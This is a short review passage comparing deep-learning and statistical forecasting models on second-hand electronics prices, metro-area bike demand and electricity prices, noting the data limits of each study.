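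A straight trend line does not fit the falling prices of used electronics well. In *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics*, Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) forecast the prices of more than 100 phones and laptops on Polish websites. For forecasts a year ahead, N-BEATS had an average percentage error of 8.5%, compared with 14.9% for the best classical model. For forecasts one to seven days ahead, all the models had errors close to 0.7%, and the naive forecast was competitive.

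The short-horizon tie is not very informative, because each price in the data is an average over the previous 30 days, so today's price and tomorrow's are computed from almost the same data. The one-year result is more informative, but the data cover only one market from January 2022 to March 2025. That leaves few separate years to test on, and prices of similar products tend to fall together.

In contrast, *Do Operators Need Deep Learning to Forecast Shared-Bike Demand Around Metro Stations?* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a statistical method matched the best of three types of neural network at individual stations in Shanghai and had the lowest average error for the city's total. The method scales each station's usual daily pattern by recent demand and pulls noisy estimates towards those of other stations. On the same raw records, its error was 16 to 41% lower than the published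 errors of a more elaborate network. The data cover 342 stations but only 20 days during a COVID-19 wave, which gave the networks little to learn from, and the comparison included no pretrained models.

Pretrained models have a clearer advantage when they can use information about the future. On German electricity prices, Meyer and colleagues cut the quantile loss of t0's smaller version by 51% by giving it the grid operator's forecasts of demand, solar power and wind power. On hourly prices in Texas over 29 months, both versions of t0 had 38% lower absolute error than a rule that repeats earlier prices. Neither test included an ARIMA model with the same extra inputs, so they do not show how much of the gain requires a neural network.
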